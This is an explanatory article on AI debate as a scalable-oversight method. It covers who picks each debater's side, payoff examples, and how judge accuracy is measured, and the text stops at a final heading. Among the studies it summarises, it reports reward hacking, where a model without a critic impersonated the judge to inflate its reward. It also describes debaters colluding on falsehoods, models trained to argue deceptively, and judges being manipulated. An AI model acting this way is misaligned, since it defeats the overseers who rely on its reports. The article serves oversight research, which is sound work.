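# Choosing, conceding and declining a side in AI debate protocols

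## How a debate game works and who decides each debater's side

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions when human supervisors cannot easily check the answers. Two models argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict serves as the reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several proposed methods of scalable oversight, which means giving accurate feedback to systems that know or can do more than the people supervising them.

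Researchers have run some debates in which each debater picks the answer it will defend, and others in which answers are assigned, so a debater may have to defend a claim it would otherwise reject. The rules also differ on whether a debater may agree with its opponent, give up, or refuse to take part. These choices determine which behaviour the reward can reinforce, and so what a model can learn from debating.

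In ordinary training from human feedback, a person scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the person cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training rewards convincing answers even when they are wrong. Debate addresses this by adding an opponent of equal ability, who can raise points the person would have missed. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh the passport problem but does not have to think of it. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim to be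 tested in each setting.

### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning uses the judge's verdicts to train debaters. A model produces outputs, the judge scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In self-play, a single model argues both sides, so its opponent improves as it does.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this procedure at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, playing "Alice", writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The same model, given a different prompt, plays "Bob" and writes a critique of the solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges whether Alice's final answer is right. The researchers sample that verdict eight times. Alice's reward, r, is the share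 of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Roughly half of each training batch updates the model as Alice and half as Bob, while the judge stays frozen. The problems have reference answers, which the researchers use to measure the effects of training but not to compute rewards.

They also trained the model without Bob, rewarding it only on the judge's opinion of the solution. That model learned to insert passages in which it impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training nearly every solution contained them. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, a pattern known as reward hacking. With Bob, accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without him, and did not decline afterwards. This result depended on a word limit for critiques. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques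 grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length.

Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the debate can stop once the debaters have stated their answers, so a user can ask a question and get an answer without an opponent or a judge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, would continue debate training in the background during deployment to keep the system's error rate from drifting upwards, but they too use the arguments as a means of getting trustworthy answers.

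### What the reward can change

A debater's output has two parts, an answer a and an argument s for that answer. Given a question q, the chance that the model produces both is

P(a, s | q) = P(a | q) × P(s | q, a).

If the debater picks its own answer, reward can act on both factors, and a model that tends to lose when it defends false answers will learn to give fewer of them. If the experimenter writes the answer into the prompt, the model never draws an answer from P(a | q), so reward acts only on the second factor, how well the model argues for the assigned answer.

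In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Their algorithm compared two speeches defending the same side of the same question and shifted the model towards the one with the higher reward, so no comparison could teach the model to prefer one answer to the other. The model did learn to argue better, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. In the mathematics runs at Google DeepMind, by contrast, different attempts at a problem can end in different final answers, so the rewards directly affect which answer the model gives next time. A model uses the same weights to argue and to answer questions, so practice at defending assigned sides might still change its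 answers, but the reward does not push that change towards the truth.

The same difference appears without any training under best-of-N sampling, in which the experimenter draws N outputs from a model, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used it to make debaters more persuasive. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used it in 2026 as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, since both push a model towards outputs that the judge scores highly. If some of ten drafts give the correct answer and others a wrong one, keeping the top-scoring draft can change which answer comes out. If all ten defend an answer supplied by the experimenter, the selected draft is only the most persuasive case for that answer. Best-of-N is a limited proxy because it can only pick among outputs the model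 already produces and cannot show a trick learned on one question spreading to others.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge's verdict is correct. Khan and colleagues measure it in debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has a more capable debater. Proposer accuracy is the share of questions for which a debater proposes the correct answer. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts those answers and rejects the other 40, proposer accuracy is 60% and judge accuracy is 100%.

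Arcadia Alignment treats proposer accuracy as the figure that matters for training, because people will use the trained model's answers. An experiment that assigns one debater the true answer and the other the false one cannot measure proposer accuracy, because the assignment itself makes half the answers correct. It can report only judge accuracy.

Judge accuracy can be misleading when debaters write their own answers. If 90% of the proposals are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 90% but provides no useful signal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore score judges separately on correct and incorrect proposals and average the two results. All these measures require somebody to know the right answers. Debate training directly raises the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge sides with a given debater, which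 can be measured without knowing the right answers. Experimenters use questions with known answers to find out whether accuracy rises with the win rate.

Researchers usually measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues devised consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst case of training from human feedback. The judge hears only one expert, and the experimenters randomly assign that expert the wrong answer half the time. People played every role in their study, and judges were 84% accurate in debate and 74% accurate in consultancy. A real model might be wrong much less than half the time. In open consultancy, the model instead chooses which answer to argue for.

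### Where a rule can fix or free a side

Debate protocols differ in who picks each debater's side. Under free choice, each debater picks its own answer, possibly the same one as its opponent, as the 2018 proposal allowed. An assigned side is an answer that the experimenter gives a debater to defend, whatever the debater believes. Most experiments since 2018 have assigned sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement about a scientific or technological development to defend and another copy a false one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) introduced open debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In open debate, one debater picks its answer and the other must defend the opposite. Any of these rules can include precommitment,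 which requires a debater to state its answer before the arguments begin and forbids it to change that answer later. A debater might also refuse to argue a side at all, and the rules can permit refusal, penalise it or fail to provide for it.

In debates about a single proposed answer, the next chance to choose a side comes when the critic replies. A proposer writes the answer and defends it, and a critic assesses it. Under forced objection, the critic gains only when the judge rejects the answer. Other protocols let the critic endorse the answer instead. In the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the critic commits to "agree" or "disagree" before any speeches, and the debaters can both win or both lose. Such rewards are mixed-sum, whereas in a zero-sum game one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Permission to agree has little effect unless the reward supports it. One of the prompts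 in the 2026 mathematics runs told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but his reward of 1 − r still grew with every vote against Alice, so the rule was in effect forced objection. By late in training, he rarely conceded anything.

A debater can also concede a point or the whole debate after the arguments have begun. Irving and colleagues expected a debater to resign once it no longer believed another statement could change the judge's mind. Elasky and colleagues do not let debaters switch positions partway through. Carro and colleagues went further and required every argument to fit a broader stance that matched the debater's assigned statement. They worried that models tuned to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words, leaving the judge with no real disagreement to settle.

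### A running example

A small numerical example makes it possible to compare these rules. Take a question with two candidate answers, a true one, T, and a false one, F. When one debater argues for T and the other for F, the judge picks T with probability p = 0.7. The debater whose answer the judge picks receives +1 and the other receives −1. Arguing for T against F is then worth, on average,

0.7 × (+1) + 0.3 × (−1) = 2p − 1 = 0.4,

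and arguing for F against T is worth −0.4. If p were 0.5, truth and falsehood would pay the same, and below 0.5 the false answer would be the better one to defend. The scale itself is a convenience. Rewards of r and 1 − r, as in the Google DeepMind runs, add up to one where these add up to zero, but they rank a debater's options in the same order.

A p of 0.7 is moderate compared with published results. Khan and colleagues report accuracies of 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges on questions about stories the judges could not read. Carro and colleagues' human judges, who initially leaned the wrong way, picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it.

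Figures like these are averages over many questions, while p belongs to one question argued many times. A judge could average 70% by having a 70% chance of choosing the truth on every question, in which case a debater always does best to argue for T. A judge could also average 70% by always being right on seven questions in ten and always wrong on the other three, and on those three a debater does best to argue for F.

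The example also keeps p fixed, but p may change in real training. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found no such clear trend on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could.

The payoffs of 0.4 and −0.4 apply only when T and F each have a defender. The rules must separately specify the payoffs for when both debaters argue for T, a critic endorses T, or one debater resigns halfway.

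## Free choice of answer in the original proposal

The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

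For step 4, the original proposal suggests telling the judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Under that instruction, a debate has a winner even when both debaters gave the same answer, because the judge can still prefer one debater's statements.

In a passage headed "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues contrast this game with court cases and competitive debating, where a speaker usually has to defend a given side. Their debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has the job of fooling the judge. They avoid assigning that job because the designer would have to define in advance what counts as fooling the judge, which they say nobody can do, and because it would explicitly train a model to deceive.

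Free choice removes the instruction to deceive, but a debater can still win by deceiving. Irving and colleagues concede that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but reply that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions. They would tell the judge to punish misleading behaviour whenever the other debater exposes it, even if the original question remains unsettled. They would also let a debater win by finding a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered.

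### What has to hold for honesty to win

Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they call this their central claim. In the simplest version of the holiday question, the judge can correctly compare any two destinations. The first debater can then win only by naming the best one, because the second can beat any other choice by naming a better destination. Longer debates are meant for cases where the judge's first comparison is wrong, as with Bali and the passport.

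In a second example from the same paper, the judge could never work out the answer alone. Alice states how many prime numbers are below a very large number x, and how many are below x/2. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob again picks the part with the wrong figure, and so on. A range of a million numbers shrinks to a single number in about twenty rounds. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that last number is prime. Bob has no winning reply if Alice's total was right, so her best move is to give the right total.

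Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. For any such problem, optimal debaters arrive at the correct answer under some fast judging procedure. Irving and colleagues treat the theorem as an analogy because it assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge that applies its procedure without error.

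If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope for three further things. The first is that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A judge's prejudices could prevent this, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a debater that opens with a popular falsehood may beat an honest opponent. Real training also only comes close to an equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues admit that they have no solid argument that nearly optimal debaters would be nearly honest.

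Their second hope is that self-play can find such an equilibrium and stay near it. They worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles in their 2026 mathematics runs by matching each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, and saw no clear sign of them. However, their critic gained only by attacking, so it kept practising attacks throughout training.

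Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that debaters may be unable to learn a winning honest strategy even when one exists. Earlier theory assumed that debaters know how the judge decides. In this paper's model, they must infer it from verdicts, one question at a time, and never see the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that opposed debaters cannot learn at all, although cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. They also show that wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes. On some problems the best learner makes only d mistakes when every verdict is right, but if k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. The second debater in this model must oppose the first, so the results do not apply directly to free choice. They do weaken the inference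 from "honesty is the best strategy" to "training will produce honesty", which the 2018 proposal also needs.

The third hope is that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as models trained without safety measures. Otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid debate. The 2026 mathematics runs offer a rough comparison. A model that Kenton and colleagues rewarded directly for matching the reference answers peaked at 77.3% accuracy, compared with 74.7% with debate.

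### The running example under free choice

In the running example, arguing for T against F is worth 0.4. Free choice also lets both debaters pick the same answer. Two equally skilled debaters then each win half the time, so their average payoff is 0. The table shows a debater's payoff for each combination of answers.

| | Opponent argues for T | Opponent argues for F |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater argues for T** | 0 | 0.4 |
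| **Debater argues for F** | −0.4 | 0 |

If the opponent argues for T, a debater gets 0 for also arguing for T and −0.4 for arguing for F. If the opponent argues for F, the debater gets 0.4 for arguing for T and 0 for also arguing for F. T is better by 0.4 in both cases, so the debater does not need to guess what its opponent will say. For other values of p, the advantage of T is 2p − 1 whichever answer the opponent chooses, so T is the better choice whenever p is above 0.5.

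At p = 0.3, every sign in the table flips. Arguing for F against T now yields 0.4, so both debaters do best to defend the false answer. The truth of T affects the payoffs only through p, the judge's tendency to be persuaded of T. Free choice therefore leads both debaters to defend whichever answer persuades the judge, and that answer is true only where the central claim holds.

Whether p is 0.7 or 0.3, the debaters end up agreeing and their average payoff is 0, so an observer could not tell the two situations apart from their agreement or their rewards. The judge from the first section is always right on seven questions in ten and always wrong on the other three. With this judge, fully trained debaters would both give the true answer to the seven and the same false answer to the three. Proposer accuracy would settle at 70%, and neither debater would dispute the errors.

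### Stating the answer in advance

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested their game on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. The researchers trained it on randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six such pixels and 48.2% from four. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge had six or four. They could not misreport a pixel, but a dishonest debater could pick pixels that made a 5 look like a 6. The debaters were search programs that did not learn between games. Before each move, they explored 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge to score them.

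Irving and colleagues ran the game with and without precommitment. With precommitment, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel, and the judge decided only which of the two named digits fitted the pixels better. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of the nine succeeded. Without precommitment, the liar won if the judge's first choice among all ten digits was any wrong digit. The liar could start by suggesting a 6 and switch to an 8 if the honest debater's pixels ruled out the 6.

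| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins, no precommitment | Honest debater wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The honest debater won more often than the judge was right unaided, with or without precommitment, and precommitment raised the win rate by a further 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. Irving and colleagues attribute this gain to the honest debater having fewer arguments to answer, because a liar committed to one digit has fewer ways to escape refutation. Precommitment also reduced the judge's choice from ten digits to two, which may explain part of the gain.

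The same principle applies to their debates in words. If Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Alice then changes her answer to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues accept that this would be odd between people, who are supposed to learn from a discussion, but they are considering fully trained debaters, which should have started with their best answer.

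In the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, even though they expected that debaters free to choose would both end up honest. They considered this a fair test because if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the optimal strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would adopt it. The payoff table supports the first part of that reasoning. When both debaters agree, the payoff is 0 by symmetry, so an experimenter only needs to measure T against F. With ten digits, the true one has to beat each of the nine lies, and if it does, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to name it. The experiment could not show whether training would reach that equilibrium, because its debaters were search programs that did not learn.

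The liar won on the remaining 11.1% of images in the six-pixel game with precommitment. Most of its successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, since a 5 passed easily for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. On such an image, a debater free to choose its answer would gain by naming the wrong digit against an honest opponent, and training would reinforce that choice. Irving and colleagues suspect that these lies worked because of a rule that let debaters reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater therefore could not point to a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

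### When truth wins in a formal model

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) extend the payoff table to any number of answers. In their model, the debaters pick answers simultaneously and then take turns to argue. Each pair of answers has a definite expected payoff under optimal arguing, just as T against F is worth 0.4 in the running example. If chance decides who speaks first, the table is symmetric, meaning that exchanging the two answers reverses the sign of the payoff. Choosing an answer then means choosing a row of the table. They call a debate truth-promoting if every optimal way of playing it produces a correct answer.

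To find out which debates have this property, they study a simplified kind called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a number that depends on some of them. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and each debater gets N arguments. The judge begins with accurate probabilities, updates them on every revealed feature, and finishes with an estimate of the answer. A debater's payoff is its opponent's distance from that estimate minus its own. If the judge finishes at 0.8 and the debaters answered 0.7 and 0.3, the first debater's payoff is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Each debater therefore does best to answer with the estimate it expects the judge to reach.

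If the correct answer in this model depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The judge is then certain to reach the truth, so both debaters do best to state it at the outset. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Kovařík and Carey describe several ways that debates go wrong when they are too short. One is that some questions are unfair to one side. For example, if a statement is true only when many conditions hold, the honest debater has to establish all of them, while its opponent can talk about something else.

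Other questions leave the judge undecided until the end. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of features are present and 0 if the number is even, and each feature is as likely to be present as absent. The judge's estimate stays at one half until the last relevant feature is revealed. If the debate has too few arguments to reveal all of these features, both debaters do best to answer one half, which is never correct.

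A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. An example would be the passport objection, which the expedited service solves. The honest debater has to use at least one turn to answer each such problem, and enough of them exhaust the judge's patience.

These failures occur even though the model's judge weighs each revealed feature correctly and its debaters cannot lie about features. A biased judge would add to them. According to the model, if the payoffs change a lot when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. An experimenter can test for such a change without knowing any correct answers. In the digit experiment with six pixels, moving second raised the honest debater's win rate by 14 points without precommitment and by only 3 points with it.

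### When both debaters choose the same answer

Once both debaters in the running example have learned to pick T, they have nothing left to argue about. Kovařík and Carey find the same outcome in feature debates where every argument is an independent piece of evidence. Each of these debates has exactly one optimal answer, and both debaters give it. This is fine for a user who only wants the answer, but it weakens further training, because the reward can favour one answer over another only if the debaters sometimes give different answers.

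If each debater independently picks T with probability x, they disagree in a fraction 2x(1 − x) of debates. This is 48% at x = 0.6, 9.5% at x = 0.95, and about 2% at x = 0.99. Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would disagree even less often.

In the remaining debates, where both debaters chose the same answer, one still receives +1 and the other −1. Neither can gain by attacking that answer, because the objection would count equally against both. The verdict depends on other differences between their statements, so the reward can only change how the model argues. In this respect, a debate between two debaters that chose T resembles one in which the experimenter assigned T to both.

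Wells and colleagues ran into the problem in 2026, in experiments on training debaters. They did not want to assign positions, but when two debaters each proposed a solution, the solutions were often essentially the same. The debaters then agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial and irrelevant details. Wells and colleagues got more substantial disagreement by having one debater propose a solution and the other criticise it, and they used that format for the training runs they reported. The model in those runs could already solve most of its mathematics problems before training, as Kenton and colleagues point out when comparing the experiments with their own, so two copies of it would seldom disagree.

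Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 on coding and reasoning debates in which participants could choose their positions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers, without arguments, did as well as or better than judges under either protocol. The main difficulty was that when both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible argument, and reading a debate made them more likely to do so. Free choice does not prevent this, because the judge never hears the case for the correct answer if neither debater picks it.

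Elasky and Nakasako also abandoned a format with two proposers. They realised that if the judge scores each debater only on the quality of its final answer, neither has any incentive to engage with the other, which makes the format closer to two consultancies than to a debate. The 2018 game avoids this by making the reward relative, so that a debater gains by exposing its opponent's mistake, but that incentive disappears when the two answers are the same.

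Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly, but rejected the idea. They argue that nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false. In the running example, suppose each debater receives b whenever the two answers match. Against an opponent that argues for F, a debater receives 0.4 for choosing T and b for choosing F. If b is more than 0.4 and both debaters defend the false answer, neither has a reason to switch, even though the judge would side with the truth seven times out of ten.

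## Why experiments assign sides and what their accuracy figures mean

Free choice makes debate hard to study, because two good debaters tend to pick the same answer. An experiment that tests whether a judge can tell truth from falsehood needs someone to defend the falsehood. Michael and colleagues give this as their reason for departing from the 2018 rules and always assigning one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one.

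In the running example, an assigned debate between T and F measures p directly. The judge picks T in 70% of debates, so judge accuracy is 70%.

On a yes-or-no question, assigning the debaters opposite sides guarantees that one is right, even if the experimenter does not know which. An open question requires someone to supply a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and most experimenters take both from multiple-choice tests. Outside an experiment, the correct answer may be unknown. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, said researchers had not sufficiently explored how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training still pushes the model in the right direction.

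Assigning opposite sides does not guarantee that debaters will engage with each other's arguments either. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debate on questions that invite common misconceptions and lists as one limitation its assumption that both debaters will faithfully argue against each other. In the 2023 study, judges rated from 1 to 5 how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments. Human debaters averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6.

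Michael and colleagues compare assigned debate with common-law courts, where each party has an advocate so that the best evidence for both sides comes out. Critics of those courts complain that one side often has the better lawyer or more money, a problem that two copies of the same model would not have. In some other legal systems, a neutral magistrate investigates instead. An AI magistrate would need to have an incentive to seek the truth already, and debate is a proposal for creating that incentive.

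### Honest debaters in dishonest roles

Early language models argued too poorly to test debate, so researchers used people as debaters, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had recommended in 2019. But a person who knows the right answer and can choose a side will usually defend that answer, so experiments assign sides to ensure that someone argues for a wrong one.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The researchers kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time, so a debater free to choose a side would nearly always have known which answer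 to pick. Each debater's score rose with the final probability the judge gave to their answer, which gave the debater assigned the wrong answer a reason to argue for it well.

Dishonest human consultants, who faced no opponent, deceived their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent can supply that evidence, which helps to explain why judges in this study were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to make good use of the story, which was the most common fault.

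When GPT-4 took over the speaking roles, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 lied poorly, and judges were 87% accurate when it defended a false answer but only 74% when it defended a true one, perhaps because a clumsy lie reveals more about the correct answer than an honest argument does. A judge's accuracy in an assigned-side experiment therefore depends partly on how well the speakers can defend an answer they would not have chosen.

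Newer models also tend to argue for the correct answer when they can choose a side. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. They point out that experiments with assigned sides assume current models can imitate a dishonest model reasonably well.

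An answer key shows which side is false, but not which debater is arguing against its beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. If a model believes a wrong answer, the copy assigned to that answer may argue as persuasively as the copy assigned to the correct one. Part of the measured advantage of truth may therefore come from sincerity, and that part would disappear or reverse on questions the model gets wrong, where it is most important for training that the judge resist the model.

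### Even odds

Random assignment also fixes the starting odds at 50/50. Fabien Roger questioned this practice in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, arguing that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that picks its own answer. Julian Michael defended the practice in a reply.

His main reason was that it makes the final accuracies comparable. If a model trained on human feedback is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by accepting all its answers, without supervising it. A judge can't do this when two debaters are randomly assigned their answers, so it would be unfair to compare judge accuracy in those debates with that 90%.

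Even odds also make it easier to detect a difference between two methods. A protocol can remove up to one bit of uncertainty when two answers are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits when one answer is 90% likely to be right. Michael added that nobody had yet got debate training to work, so researchers had no clear basis for assigning any other odds.

He did not recommend 50/50 consultancy for answering real questions. He wrote that, in practice, the reward for winning debates should also shape which answer the model picks, and that researchers should compare open consultancy with an equally open form of debate. He could also imagine consultancy closing much of its gap with debate once models train under both. Roger accepted that randomly assigned consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work.

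Under even odds, a judge who knows nothing and learns nothing scores 50%. Any accuracy above that can be credited entirely to the protocol only if the judge starts out ignorant. The judges in the 2023 study nearly did, since in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of stories with language models as debaters. Two copies of a model debated for three rounds, with one defending the correct answer and the other defending the most tempting wrong answer. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the story. Consultants argued for each answer in turn, so they defended the correct one half the time.

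| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so debate added 28 percentage points to their accuracy, not 38. The model judges gained almost nothing from consultancy. According to Julian Michael's talk, the model judge chose the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, so it could not score much above 50% when half the consultants argued for the wrong answer. Its accuracy fell further with more persuasive consultants but rose with more persuasive debaters.

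In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, acted as judges. Across the tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues warn that assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the result shows only that a judge does better by always hearing both sides than by hearing only the wrong side half the time.

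A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than when they answer alone. On the three tasks where only the debaters could read a source text, debate improved accuracy for every judge except Gemma 7B, but judges who read the text themselves did better still. On five other tasks, which covered mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. There, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Much of the accuracy above 50% on these five tasks therefore came from what the judges could work out alone.

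### The judge who always agrees

Suppose a model picks its own answers and is right on 88 questions out of 100, the rate Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved on the tasks with a source text. A judge who always agrees with it scores 88% and catches none of the 12 errors. If the experimenter instead assigns the model the right answer on half the questions and the wrong one on the rest, the same judge scores 50%.

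Another judge might weigh each argument, accepting 85% of right answers and rejecting 75% of wrong ones. If the speaker is right in a share r of cases, and the judge's accuracy is a when the speaker is right and b when the speaker is wrong, then overall accuracy is

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

| | Judge who always agrees | Judge who weighs arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the speaker is right (a) | 100% | 85% |
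| Accuracy when the speaker is wrong (b) | 0% | 75% |
| Overall, assigned sides (r = 0.5) | 50% | 80% |
| Overall, chosen sides (r = 0.88) | 88% | 83.8% |

The judge who weighs arguments is 30 points more accurate than the judge who always agrees when sides are assigned, but about 4 points less accurate when sides are chosen, although neither judge's behaviour changes. Accuracy figures from assigned and chosen sides therefore cannot be compared directly. The judge who weighs arguments is much more useful for training, because the one who always agrees gives every answer the same reward, so training does not favour the right ones.

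Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this arrangement OpenTrust. They note that with a weak judge and a strong, mostly truthful model, OpenTrust would be more accurate than any real oversight method, even though it provides no oversight.

People can do worse than a judge who always agrees with the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 participants hard two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and let them talk with a language model before answering. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, but participants who talked with it were right on only 69%. Others, who first read the model's arguments for both answers, were right on 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

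Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they exchanged no messages with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy without anyone finding a mistake in the model's reasoning, and it helps less as models come to know more than their users.

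Measuring accuracy separately for when the speaker is right and when the speaker is wrong reveals this kind of deference. In a longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues (2025) report that reading arguments for both answers improved participants' accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

Elasky and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of a and b. It is 50% for the judge who always agrees and 80% for the one who weighs arguments, whatever the value of r. Even with this measure, the two kinds of experiment are not fully interchangeable, because the errors a model chooses for itself may be harder to catch. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer errors when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it. They suggest this is because the questions a model gets wrong are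 harder than average.

Assigning sides supplies as many wrong answers as right ones, a practical advantage that Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. If a model picks its own answers and makes 12 errors in 100, an estimate that the judge catches 75% of errors has a standard error of about 12.5 percentage points. With 50 wrong answers, it is about 6 points. But a judge who knows that half the answers are wrong has little reason to defer to the model, so the experiment cannot measure how much a model's good reputation makes people careless.

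Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different measure, the agent score difference. It compares how much of the judge's belief a model wins by arguing for the true answer with how much it wins by arguing for the false one:

log(probability given to the true answer after the model argues for it) − log(probability given to the false answer after the model argues for it).

If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, their natural logs differ by about 0.29. If the judge always agrees, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so the model gains nothing by being truthful.

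The measure was tested on 100 school mathematics problems. Some of the models that argued had a calculator, which the judge, GPT-4o mini, lacked. Debate produced the largest difference. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide without hearing the model, apparently because questioning the consultant left the judge more open to manipulation. To calculate the score, an experimenter must tell the model to argue for each answer in turn, so a model that lies badly will make the protocol look better than it is.

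### Judges with opinions of their own

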